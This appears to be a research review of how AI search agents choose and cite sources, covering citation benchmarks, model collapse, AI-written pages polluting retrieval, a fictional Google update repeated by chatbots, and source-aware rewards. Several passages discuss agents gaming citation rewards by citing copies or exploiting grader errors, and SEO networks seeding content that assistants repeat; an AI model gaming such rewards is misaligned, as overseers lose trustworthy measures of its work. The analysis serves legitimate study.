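Developers might not notice a decline in source quality, because many evaluations of citations, like the rewards, do not measure it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8 percent, with 98.7 percent working links and 95.7 percent relevant pages.

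They call the third measure "Fact Check" and describe the results as factual accuracy, but the grader only checks whether the cited page supports the claim, so it can fail true claims and pass false ones. An answer that cited Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking would pass all three tests.

The omission also affects one of their conclusions. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so Onweller and colleagues infer that the models got worse at combining facts but not at selecting sources. That inference goes too far, because an accessible, relevant page can still come from a content farm. With 150 tool calls, a model might be using much lower-ranked search results, and the test wouldn't detect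 the change.

The relevance grader also reads only the first 5,000 characters of each page. This is enough for most blog posts, but may cover only the introduction of a long official report. The evaluation may therefore underrate some of the best sources, as a citation-support reward can.

Tests that check only whether links work reveal even less about the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that between 5 and 18 percent of cited addresses didn't work, depending on the model. When models could use a link checker and correct their answers, the share fell below 1 percent. But a link checker rarely catches content farms, because their links usually work. Academic publishers often block automated requests, so the checker can't confirm that their pages exist. A model that kept only confirmed links would therefore lose many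 journal articles. The models in the study evidently kept some unconfirmed links, since these made up 10 to 20 percent of the links in their final answers.

*DeepTRACE* builds a table of every statement and every listed source, and a language model decides for each pair whether the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across systems. The researchers compared 100 of the model's decisions with those of human annotators and found a correlation of only 0.62. A similar grader in a training reward would make quite a few mistakes, and an agent could learn to exploit any that were consistent.

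Measuring recall as well can reveal problems that a support score misses. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small agent on a collection of scientific papers, using the reference lists of real papers as a guide to what it should cite. In one setup, the cited papers supported 58.1 percent of the agent's claims, close to the best result in the study, but its recall was only 39.6 percent, so it missed most of the papers on the real lists. These lists are an imperfect standard, because authors also overlook good papers and cite weak ones. Most questions that people ask a web agent have no comparable list.

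Graders can also rate sources directly. Anthropic used a language model to score its research system's answers on criteria that included source quality and citation accuracy. Onweller and colleagues already download every page a model cites, so they could add a source quality rating to their three tests with little extra work. Repeating their experiment on tool calls with that rating would show whether models that search more also cite worse pages.

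## Simulations and cases of models citing text written by models

Text written by a language model can affect later answers if developers train new models on it or if a search tool retrieves it while a model is answering a question.

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety until their text no longer resembles the original training data, an effect called model collapse. Druck and Smith explain this with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 16 percent chance of producing no 2. If that happens, a new die weighted to match those rolls would never show a 2, and neither would any die modeled on it. In the same way, a model trained on a limited sample of model-written text can permanently lose rare words and opinions. Some research suggests that keeping all the earlier data, including the human-written text, prevents collapse,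 but *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also cites a study in which even a very small amount of AI text caused it.

Because retrieval needs no retraining, Search Engine Journal (2026) points out, an invented fact can get from a blog into an AI answer as soon as a search engine has crawled the blog. Keeping human-written pages online also protects retrieved answers less than keeping those pages in the training data protects a model, because a model that answers from the top ten results won't use a human-written page ranked fortieth.

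### Adding AI pages to search results

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes retrieval collapse as a two-stage process. First, AI-written pages take over the top results and the sources become less diverse, though the answers may still look accurate. Then false or low-quality pages enter the results too.

To test the first stage, the researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and downloaded ten pages per question from Google's results. To simulate a content farm, they had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten original pages. They instructed the model to write like an SEO specialist and include the originals' distinctive keywords. They then added these articles to the originals one at a time. They ranked the growing pool with either BM25 or GPT-5-nano,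 had GPT-5-nano answer the question from the top ten pages, and used the larger GPT-5-mini to check the answer.

| Ranked by | AI pages added | AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
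| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5 | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10 | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

At the end, AI pages held about 80 percent of the top ten places. They would have held 67 percent if the rankers had picked pages at random. About 40 percent of the AI pages made the top ten, compared with about 20 percent of the originals.

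Some of this advantage came from the AI pages containing the correct answer more often. According to GPT-5-mini, 66.8 percent of them did, compared with 51.7 percent of the originals, probably because each AI page drew on several originals and had more chances to include it. If the rankers had chosen at random from only the pages with the correct answer, about 72 percent of the top ten would have been AI-written. The keywords may explain much of the rest, at least for BM25, which ranks by matching words.

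Accuracy probably held steady because the AI pages were at least as likely to contain the answer as the pages they displaced. With 1,000 questions, changes of a percentage point or two could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because the sources had become less diverse, but they infer this from the AI share rather than measuring diversity separately. An article that merges five originals could cover more viewpoints than any one of them. The loss of independence is clearer, because all 20 articles on a question go back to the same ten pages. If eight of them agree, an agent may be looking at one original claim repeated eight times.

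In a second experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. When these articles were 67 percent of the pool, they made up 19 percent of the top ten under BM25 and less than 0.1 percent when GPT-5-nano did the ranking. The answers almost never cited them. Yu and colleagues say the language model detected the poor pages, but false answers alone can't explain its rankings, because 38 percent of these articles still contained the correct answer. The articles also lacked the originals' keywords, which may have lowered their rank under both rankers.

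Neither experiment includes the cycle that causes concern. Every article in the first came directly from the original pages, not from another AI article. On the real web, content farms can summarize each other, and mistakes could build up from one copy to the next.

### Pages written from other AI pages

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) took 200 factual questions from each of four datasets and had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, answer them from memory. They added the answers to a collection of human-written documents. From then on, the models answered using documents that a search retrieved from this collection, and the researchers added each new set of answers to it. The cycle ran for ten rounds in all.

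AI text rose quickly in the rankings. After the first round, with only five AI documents per question in the collection, AI text filled 67 to 80 percent of the top five places with the neural retriever Contriever and 20 to 58 percent with BM25. By the tenth round, human-written text filled less than 10 percent of the top 50 places in all four collections.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because five models writing one document per question for ten rounds produce 50 documents on each question, enough to fill the top 50 by themselves. A general collection contains few human-written documents about any one question, so even a fair retriever would rank most human-written documents below 50 written specifically to answer it.

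The accuracy results are more worrying. As in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, average accuracy stayed about the same. This was because the models kept getting the same questions right and the same questions wrong. In the later rounds, fewer than 1 percent of questions switched between right and wrong.

By the tenth round, the top five documents almost always included the right answer when a model answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered wrongly. Correct human-written documents existed for some of the questions answered wrongly, but the models' own wrong answers had pushed them down the ranking. On two of the collections, the share of questions with a correct document in the top five fell by an average of 21 and 19 percent between the first round and the last.

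Average accuracy can stay steady even when the system stops correcting its mistakes. The accuracy figures from Yu and colleagues wouldn't reveal this, because they don't show whether the same questions went wrong each time.

The simulation probably exaggerates how fast this happens. Few people publish 50 AI-written answers to an obscure factual question, and the models it used are old. Unlike research agents, those models also could not look further when the first results were poor.

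### How answers lose their variety

It's good for every response to agree when a question has one right answer, but Druck and Smith studied questions where responses ought to vary, such as which Twitch streamers are best or how to improve one's personal branding.

Their *RAG Collapse* takes its name from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. For each question, they started with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer, and the articles became source material for the next round. The three simulations differ in how they add the articles:

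| Simulation | What happens in each round | Rounds | "Best X" questions collapsed, first and last round | Editorial questions collapsed, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace all the pages | 10 | 3% and 88% | 30% and 91% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page | 20 | 3% and 88% | 21% and 95% |
| Search | One new article joins a pool, and a search picks ten passages from it | 30 | 2% and 77% | 32% and 75% |

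These results are for GPT-5.2 Chat. A "best X" question counts as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same products, people or places. An editorial question counts as collapsed when a grader judges that the answers in every pair it checks are paraphrases of each other. The editorial measure is noisy, because Replace All and Replace One start identically, with the same 57 editorial questions, yet 17 counted as collapsed at the start of one and 12 at the start of the other.

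In the Twitch example, all ten of the first answers named Kai Cenat, about half named xQc, and two named Squeezie. By the fifth round of Replace One, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in every answer, and Ninja, whom many of the first answers had named, was in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers remained each time, so the final list depended partly on chance.

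Across all models and designs, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 percent) ended in collapse. The Search design is the most realistic because the new articles have to compete with the original pages. In its 1,002 simulations, the collapsed share rose from 8 percent in the first round to 75 percent at the end. When Druck and Smith added no articles, the answers did not collapse.

The collapse also happened with other companies' models. In Replace One, 92 percent of "best X" questions collapsed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. Questions whose first answers named many different things were somewhat more resistant to collapse (correlation −0.34).

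A single page written by the model had a surprisingly large effect. In the second round of Replace One, when there was only one such page, 22.8 percent of "best X" questions had already collapsed, compared with 28.7 percent when every page was replaced at once.

### Whether models prefer their own articles

Druck and Smith think the models favor their own writing. In that second round, the citation rate was 38.9 percent for the model's own article. Among original pages, it was 9.4 percent for those a detector flagged as AI-generated and 7.4 percent for human-written ones, so AI authorship in general made little difference.

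Druck and Smith tested whether the model's articles were cited more often because they were better. They had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the model's articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. Among pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model's own articles still had a citation rate of 38.2 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the originals. A regression on all eight scores gave a similar result, with self-authorship adding about 26 percentage points.

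This control is useful but leaves another explanation open. The model wrote its article by summarizing the original pages, then answered the same question using the article and most of those pages. An article that combines the pages' main points is natural to cite, whoever wrote it. The five-point scale also can't distinguish between two pages that both score 5, and an article expanded from an answer to this exact question may be more direct than a human-written page with the same score.

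Earlier research somewhat supports this explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 showed little preference for its own rewrites of human passages, but often chose passages it had written specifically for the question. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model is responding to the content or the style. One test would be to have a different model, or a person, write the article from the same answer. If the model cited that article just as often, self-preference would not be needed to explain the result.

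A page that publishes a model's answer to a popular question could influence an agent far more than the page's share of the search results suggests. Such pages may not be rare. Search Engine Journal cites an Ahrefs study of more than 26,000 pages that ChatGPT used as sources. Nearly 44 percent were "best X" lists, but the study doesn't show how many of those lists began as a chatbot's answer.

### What the simulation leaves out

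None of the three simulations adds new human writing to the pool. If the Search design starts with ten pages, about three-quarters of the pool is AI-written after a full run. If a new human-written page were added for every AI article, the AI share would settle near half instead.

That might not be enough to prevent collapse, since one article among five to ten pages already has a strong effect. But new human writing also brings new information, such as news of a restaurant that opened last month. The simulation includes no events after January 2026, so its answers can only draw on the first set of pages and the model's memory.

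The articles also match the question unusually well, because each one faithfully expands the model's answer to the same prompt that will retrieve it. Real AI-generated pages come from many models and prompts, and often promote a product. Druck and Smith did not test whether adding other kinds of AI-generated pages would cause collapse.

The model also gets its sources in a single batch, without their web addresses. A research agent can see the addresses, run another search, or look for a dissenting view. Druck and Smith plan to test such agents.

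### Convergence without ranking or self-preference

Answers can become more alike even when nothing favors AI text. Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies and used three small language models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. In each round, every model read a random half of the posts and added one sentence on the future of Bitcoin to the pool. After 60 rounds, about 90 percent of the pool was AI-written.

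A measure of the distance between the three models' answers fell from more than 20 to about 5. At first, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, another stressed adoption by large institutions, and the third mentioned new digital currencies. By the end, all three wrote nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, regulation, volatility and security. A biased search engine can't have caused this convergence, because the models read posts at random.

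The experiment doesn't separate the effect of AI text from the effect of reading more posts, though. Each model read half of the pool, which was 10 posts at the beginning and about 100 at the end. Summaries based on 100 posts will usually be more alike than summaries based on 10, even if people wrote all the posts. A version with 180 extra human-written posts would show how much of the convergence comes from AI text. The experiment also covers only one question.

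Wang and colleagues support this with a mathematical model in which each language model is a mixture of fixed opinions held in different proportions. After each round, the expected difference between two models shrinks to about 37 percent (1/*e*) of its previous size, because both update toward the same pool. The reasoning makes sense, but it would also apply to a pool of human writing. It explains why readers of the same material come to agree, whether the material is good or bad.

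### A Google update that never happened

Real cases can show whether AI-written text reaches AI answers outside a simulation. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray (2026) describes asking Perplexity for the latest news about SEO and AI search. Perplexity answered that Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update".

Lily Ray, who works in SEO, saw at once that Perplexity was describing a "Perspectives" core update that didn't exist. Google hadn't named its core updates in years, and "Perspectives" was already the name of a feature in its search results. Perplexity had cited two pages on SEO agencies' blogs, which Ray judged to be AI-generated. Both pages described the invented update in detail, as fact.

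The story then spread to other sites. In April 2026, months after Ray had publicly pointed out the error, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode still described the update as real. When Ray questioned one of the models further, its answers suggested that it had information that no such update had occurred.

Ray theorizes that one AI-generated article makes up a detail, automated sites copy it, other automated sites copy them, and a search tool eventually finds enough pages to treat the detail as fact. The first and last steps fit the evidence well. The copying in between is less certain, because Ray doesn't establish which page came first or which sites copied from which. A person could also have started the rumor.

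A false claim may not need to be copied by other sites before an AI system repeats it. When Ray deliberately published a fake update on her blog in January 2026, AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours, although no other site had reported it. Perplexity's answer about the September update cited only two pages, so those two may have been enough.

SEO news is prone to this kind of error because agencies want to be first with a story about any update, and early on there is little information to report. While Google was still rolling out its real core update in March 2026, Ray found AI-generated articles about the update's "winners and losers" that didn't name any sites that had won or lost.

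### ChatGPT and Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Search Engine Journal, it opened in October 2025 with 885,279 articles that the company's model Grok had written or rewritten, some of them copied from Wikipedia. Unlike most publishers of AI-generated pages, xAI discloses how it produces the text, so researchers can count citations to it without an AI-text detector.

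In January 2026, the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia in tests. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* gives as examples the Iranian government's links to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and the career of the British historian Richard Evans. Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that the model did not cite Grokipedia on better-known controversies, such as the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. One would expect this pattern if AI-generated pages matter most in data voids, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints.

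Companies that track AI answers found many more citations, but their estimates of how common these were differed. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9 percent, according to The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. The marketing firm Profound estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18.

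Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations, but that explains only part of the gap between their figures. If each response had ten citations and Grokipedia supplied one of them in 1.9 percent of responses, it would account for 0.19 percent of citations, still about ten times Profound's estimate. The companies probably tracked different prompts. Ahrefs also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers and 567 AI Overviews, but in only two Perplexity answers.

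By any of these counts, Grokipedia was a minor source. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* gives Wikipedia 70 times as many AI citations.

Its share also seems to have fallen. Search Engine Journal reports that Grokipedia had lost most of its visibility in Google by mid-February 2026. Stan Ventures (2026), an SEO agency, says that AI Overviews stopped citing it at almost the same time, and that ChatGPT had stopped earlier. An agency blog is weak evidence, as Ray's case shows. But if the timing is right, Google's ranking kept Grokipedia out of AI Overviews without a rule specifically excluding it.

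### What a citation to AI text proves

These cases establish that AI search tools sometimes present a model's text as a source, and that the text can be wrong. They can't show how often this happens. Ray noticed the invented update because she knows the subject well, but a false claim about a less familiar subject might go unnoticed. Cases where a chatbot cites an AI-generated page that is correct are also unlikely to be reported.

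An answer that cites Grokipedia may still be correct. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports on a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles. Many of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial number differed in style, sources and political leaning. If an agent cites an article that closely follows Wikipedia, the main problem is that it has cited a copy.

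Other articles contain plain errors. Search Engine Journal describes an entry that said the singer Feist's father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 article. But Adair (2026) argues in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that the site shows AI is good at finding obscure facts. An agent could use the page as a lead, then check the original source and cite that instead.

It is also hard to know whether a cited page shaped the answer. Search Engine Journal reports on an analysis of AI Overviews that the New York Times commissioned from the company Oumi. With Gemini 3, 91 percent of answers to 4,326 test questions were correct, but the cited pages didn't fully support 56 percent of those correct answers. The Perspectives case is more convincing evidence that a page shaped the answer, because the update was fictional. If Perplexity's model had finished training before September 2025,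 it could hardly have learned the details except from a search.

Neither case shows a complete loop, in which a search tool's false answer becomes the basis for new pages that search tools then cite. Researchers could look for one by recording a tool's answers to questions about recent events and checking whether distinctive errors later appear on newly published pages. The timing would help show whether a page copied the tool or the reverse.

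### Why copies look like confirmation

An agent that finds the same claim on three sites has some reason to trust it more. How much more depends on whether the sites got it from independent sources.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the Perspectives update is real, and that an SEO blog has a 90 percent chance of reporting a real update and a 10 percent chance of reporting an invented one. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1, which is 9.

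| What the agent finds | Odds that the update is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| Three independent reports | 729 to 20 | 97% |
| One report and two automatic copies | 9 to 20 | 31% |

The copies add no evidence because the sites would have copied the report whether or not it was true. A blogger who checked Google's announcements before repeating the story would add some evidence, even without doing other research. An agent that mistakes the third situation for the second will be almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

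AI makes this mistake easier. A filter for duplicate text can catch a reprinted article, but a language model can reword the same claim for each site. The copies then have different titles, authors and web addresses, and often don't mention where the claim came from.

A search for a false claim also tends to find mainly pages that repeat it. Few people publish a page saying that a Google update did not happen, or that a small Tasmanian town has no hot springs, until someone has been misled.

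An agent can check some claims by looking for evidence that should exist if they were true. Google announces its core updates, so the lack of an announcement is strong evidence against an update reported in three blog posts, even if the posts agree. When ChatGPT repeated Ray's planted story, its answer included a caveat that the update didn't match Google's official communications.

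## Trials of rewards and filters that take the source into account

Perplexity cited two blogs for the invented "Perspectives" update, and both supported what it wrote. Preventing such errors therefore requires checking more than support, such as where the blogs got the story or how reliable they are. Researchers have built rewards and filters that use such information, but most have tested them on a fixed set of pages instead of the live web.

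### Counting origins instead of pages

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, look at where the cited pages got their information. Their example is four answers that all correctly name the year 1945. One cites two pages with different evidence roots, and another cites three pages with the same root. For the other two, the agent had also retrieved conflicting evidence, which it ignored in one answer and cited as support in the other. A reward for correct answers gives all four the same score.

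Zhao and colleagues then audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, an AI assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed a check against a known answer. In 85 of them (33.2 percent), several pages cited for the main claim shared a single evidence root, which they call false corroboration. Another 27 had no valid citation or only one supporting source, 32 ignored a conflict among the retrieved pages, and 85 passed every check.

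The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, Yuanbao, so the rate could differ elsewhere. Three open models had the same problem. When they rewrote the answers from the same pages, 52 to 84 percent of their answers lacked independent support, compared with 44 percent of Yuanbao's. The comparison is a little unfair to the open models, because nobody had first removed their wrong answers.

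### The six checks

The grader is a language model that reads the question, the retrieved pages and the finished answer. It stops at the first check the answer fails and labels the answer with that check's number. An answer that passes every check is labeled 7.

| Check | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing page on the right subject for its main claim |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim |
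| 3 | Cite sources with at least two evidence roots |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the retrieved pages |
| 5, if the pages agree | Summarize them without overstating or understating |
| 5, if they conflict | Name which source takes which position |
| 6, only if they conflict | Weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency, or admit that the evidence can't settle the question |

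Suppose an agent writes that Google released the Perspectives update in September 2025 and cites the two blogs. The answer passes checks 1 and 2 because both pages exist and support the claim. At check 3, the grader looks for signs of a shared origin, such as near-identical wording, the same numbers or a reference to the same earlier report. If it concludes that one blog copied the other, the answer gets a score of 3.

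If the blogs look independent, the grader considers the other retrieved pages. Suppose these include a post by Lily Ray explaining that the update never happened. An answer that leaves out the post gets a 4, and one that mentions conflicting reports without saying who reported what gets a 5. An answer that names the sources but sides with the blogs only because there are two should get a 6. An answer gets a 7 if it explains why Google's own announcements are better evidence, or says that the agent couldn't determine who is right.

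But if no retrieved page contradicts the blogs, the grader never reaches check 6. The agent can then get a 7 just by summarizing the blogs accurately, even though the update they describe never happened.

### What training changed

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model as the grader because a large one would be expensive to run on every training attempt. Real answers rarely reach the later checks, so they created more examples by rewriting answers and adding invented pages to the search results.

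The first invented pages were too easy to spot. A simple rule based on date format, clean text and length flagged 90.5 percent of them with no false alarms, so the grader could have learned to recognize fakes instead of judging evidence. After the researchers matched the invented pages to the real ones around them, the same rule flagged none. Training raised the share of correct labels from the grader from 38.3 to 83.9 percent on 1,160 test cases.

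They then used it as the only reward for Qwen3-8B, a model that wrote answers from retrieved pages it couldn't change:

reward = (label − 1) / 6

A separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1 to 40.2 percent.

| Label | Result | Answers before | Answers after |
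|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources, one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Ignored a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Poor summary or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every check | 25 | 50 |

Much of the improvement came from learning to cite sources at all. Among the answers that passed the first check, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If training had only reduced the number of answers without a valid citation, the overall mean would still have risen to about 3.77, a rise equal to about two-thirds of the total gain.

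False corroboration rose from 24 to 34 percent of all answers because many more answers reached check 3. Of the answers that reached it, 43 percent failed before training and 35 percent afterwards, so the model got modestly better at using independent sources.

The reward also gives the model a reason to cite copies. If all the support for a claim has one evidence root, an answer that cites only the original gets a label of 2 and a reward of 0.17. Adding a copy raises the label to 3 and doubles the reward. This may partly explain why single-source answers almost disappeared. The reward also unfairly penalizes single-source answers to questions that have only one proper source, such as what a hairdresser charges. Giving labels 2 and 3 the same reward would remove the incentive to add copies.

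When the retrieved support has a single root, an honest answer can't score above 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling and check for inflated scores by looking for answers that exceed it on questions with single-root support. In each such case, either the judge was wrong about independence or the model has learned to pass off copies as independent confirmation.

This check is useful because a rising average could hide that kind of gaming. But the paper reports no figures from it, so the increase in answers above label 3, from 161 to 316, could be partly inflated. A separate judge helps, but Gemini applied the same six checks as the grader, so both would miss anything those checks leave out.

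The reward had no term for correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the answers became more accurate. The model also could not search again for a second independent source, though doing so is probably the most useful habit a research agent could learn from such a reward.

### When poor sources agree

An earlier version of the decision tree also included a check on the quality of sources that agreed with each other. Only 1 of the 81 Yuanbao answers that reached this check failed it, and Zhao and colleagues later removed the check. Restoring it might therefore change little unless the grader became stricter. Without it, content farms with separate evidence roots can pass if they agree.

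Spammers can also make it look as if many sources agree. *GEOHunter* maps a network of accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms that appear to promote paying clients. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles under 716 titles, many of which called it the "king" of road bikes, above four "queens". When asked to rank road-bike brands, Baidu's assistant repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Its answers drew on 98 references, 51 of which had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

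The same party probably paid for many of these articles, but a grader looking for shared wording could easily count several independent origins. Posting times are better evidence of the connection. After one account on the video platform Bilibili posted about a client, the next account typically followed within about 24 hours, compared with 90 hours if the timing had been random. An agent that reads only the text of a few pages can't see this pattern.

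The researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, about product categories that the network targets. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the retrievable cited pages came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the upper one counts any page that names the client, including genuine reporting.

Repetition across sources may help a page get cited. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that citation was strongly associated with how well the content fit the question and whether other sources carried the same content. A site quality score was a much weaker predictor.

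### Where each remedy acts

The other remedies apply at different points between the search and the finished report.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Search engines' spam policies and retraining of retrieval models | Retrieval: which pages the agent can find |
| Authority scores, domain lists and AI detectors as filters | Retrieval: which of those pages reach the agent |
| Instructions to prefer primary sources | Both: how the agent searches and which pages it cites |
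| Page-quality scores as a reward | Both, if the agent controls its searches during training |
| Reward for independent sources, as tested | Writing only |

A retrieval filter removes pages before the agent sees them, so they can't influence its answer, but the agent also can't correct the filter's mistakes.

### Authority scores and trusted domains

Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) report the most encouraging test of a filter in *AuthorityBench*. They wrote 120 yes/no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as medicine, and collected ten pages for each from Bing, choosing a mix of well-linked and poorly linked sites. A language model scored each source's authority from its web address alone, then answered the question from the highest-scoring pages.

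With no filter, Qwen3-14B answered 58.3 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 76.7 percent correctly when given only the page with the highest authority score, and 51.7 percent when given only the most relevant page. All five models tested improved, by 13 to 18 percentage points when each was given the number of pages that worked best for it.

These gains are large, but the researchers chose subjects where poor sources often give plausible wrong answers, which favors an authority filter. The models were also small and are now old. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the domains deployed agents cite are already more popular, on the whole, than those in their search results, so a filter might help these agents less.

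A gentler method lowers a page's rank without removing it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each page's similarity to the query by a reliability weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

If official pages had a weight of 1 and blogs 0.5, a blog would have to match the query twice as closely to rank level with an official page. In a collection of 120 health documents, weighting by source raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48 to 72 percent. However, the documents came with information that identified the unreliable sources, and content farms on the open web don't carry such labels.

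Authority is hardest to judge in the middle of the scale. The better models that Yao and colleagues tested almost always picked the more authoritative of two domains when the gap was large, but were often wrong when it was small. Showing them page text helped with close pairs but usually made their rankings of longer lists worse. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a simulated internet for testing agents, leaves out medium-credibility sites because models in pilot tests struggled to tell them from more and less credible ones.

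Many good small websites probably fall in that middle range or below it. Yao and colleagues use PageRank as their standard for authority, which they acknowledge can rank a respected academic blog below a general news aggregator. PageRank also underrates some official sites that few other sites link to. A strict authority filter would therefore favor large institutions and could remove the only good source on a local or specialized question.

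Lists of trusted domains are also unreliable because many popular domains let anyone publish. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found such domains among those that ten AI search platforms cited repeatedly, and test articles that the researchers placed on such sites appeared in citations and answers. In the tests for *GEOHunter*, Baidu's assistant took 27 percent of its citations from Baidu's own self-publishing platform. A list that trusts or blocks the whole platform treats a hospital's account the same as a spammer's.

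### Page-quality scores as a reward

Developers could also grade the quality of each cited page during training and add the grade to the reward. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) includes an explicit term for source credibility:

content quality = α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust

A language model scores both relevance and trust, and α sets the balance between them. But this reward trains a small model that decides which agents should handle a query, so the trial doesn't show whether a model that writes reports would learn to cite better pages.

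*SOAR* (2026), short for "source-aware reinforcement learning", rewards an agent when its stated source matches the evidence it used. It does not reward the agent for using good sources, as the name might suggest.

Researchers have built several source graders for evaluation, which give an idea of how well such a reward could work. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts in fields such as journalism and policy defined six types of source, including primary, scholarly, commercial and informal. An AI judge then put 79 percent of about 150 test sources in the same category as the experts did. That may be good enough for comparing models, but an agent trained with the judge could learn to exploit any consistent pattern in its disagreements with the experts. The score also doesn't yet penalize sources for covering topics outside their expertise.

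Grading whole pages takes a lot of compute. Jin and colleagues' grader reads the full text because its accuracy dropped significantly when they gave it summaries or fragments. Dr.Credit's training produces 51,200 reports (200 rounds of 32 questions, with eight attempts at each). If each report cited ten pages, a grader would have to assess 512,000 citations, although it could reuse its scores for pages cited more than once.

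*DREAM* (2026) uses a method that takes fewer resources. A language model scores each cited domain from 1 to 10, and the report receives the average. This lowers the score of a report that cites content farms, even if the cited pages support its claims.

Such an average would be easy to game as a reward, though, because it counts each domain once. For example, a report that cites a content farm (score 2) for forty claims, and two government sites (10 each) and a newspaper (8) once each, would average 7.5. Weighting each domain by the number of claims it supports would prevent this. An agent could still learn to cite a reputable page for a claim it took from elsewhere, so the reward would also need to depend on whether the cited page supports the claim.

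Giving the agent reliability labels can have side effects too. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to check and evidence from sources labeled high or low trust. They then swapped the labels without changing the text or the source names. They think the swap should affect a model's confidence and whether it searches further, but not its verdict.

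Confidence and search requests nearly always changed as intended, but many verdicts changed too. Qwen3 models changed between 4 and 23 percent of their confident verdicts, and a model trained for fact-checking changed up to 50 percent. In one case, raising the trust label of a Facebook page changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with 95 percent confidence both times. The new verdict was correct, although the evidence had not changed.

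Most of the changes were less serious than this, because the models usually switched to or from "not enough information". A careful person might also suspend judgment after learning that the only evidence came from an unreliable site. Complete reversals, which are harder to defend, made up 13 to 40 percent of the changes in the main test.

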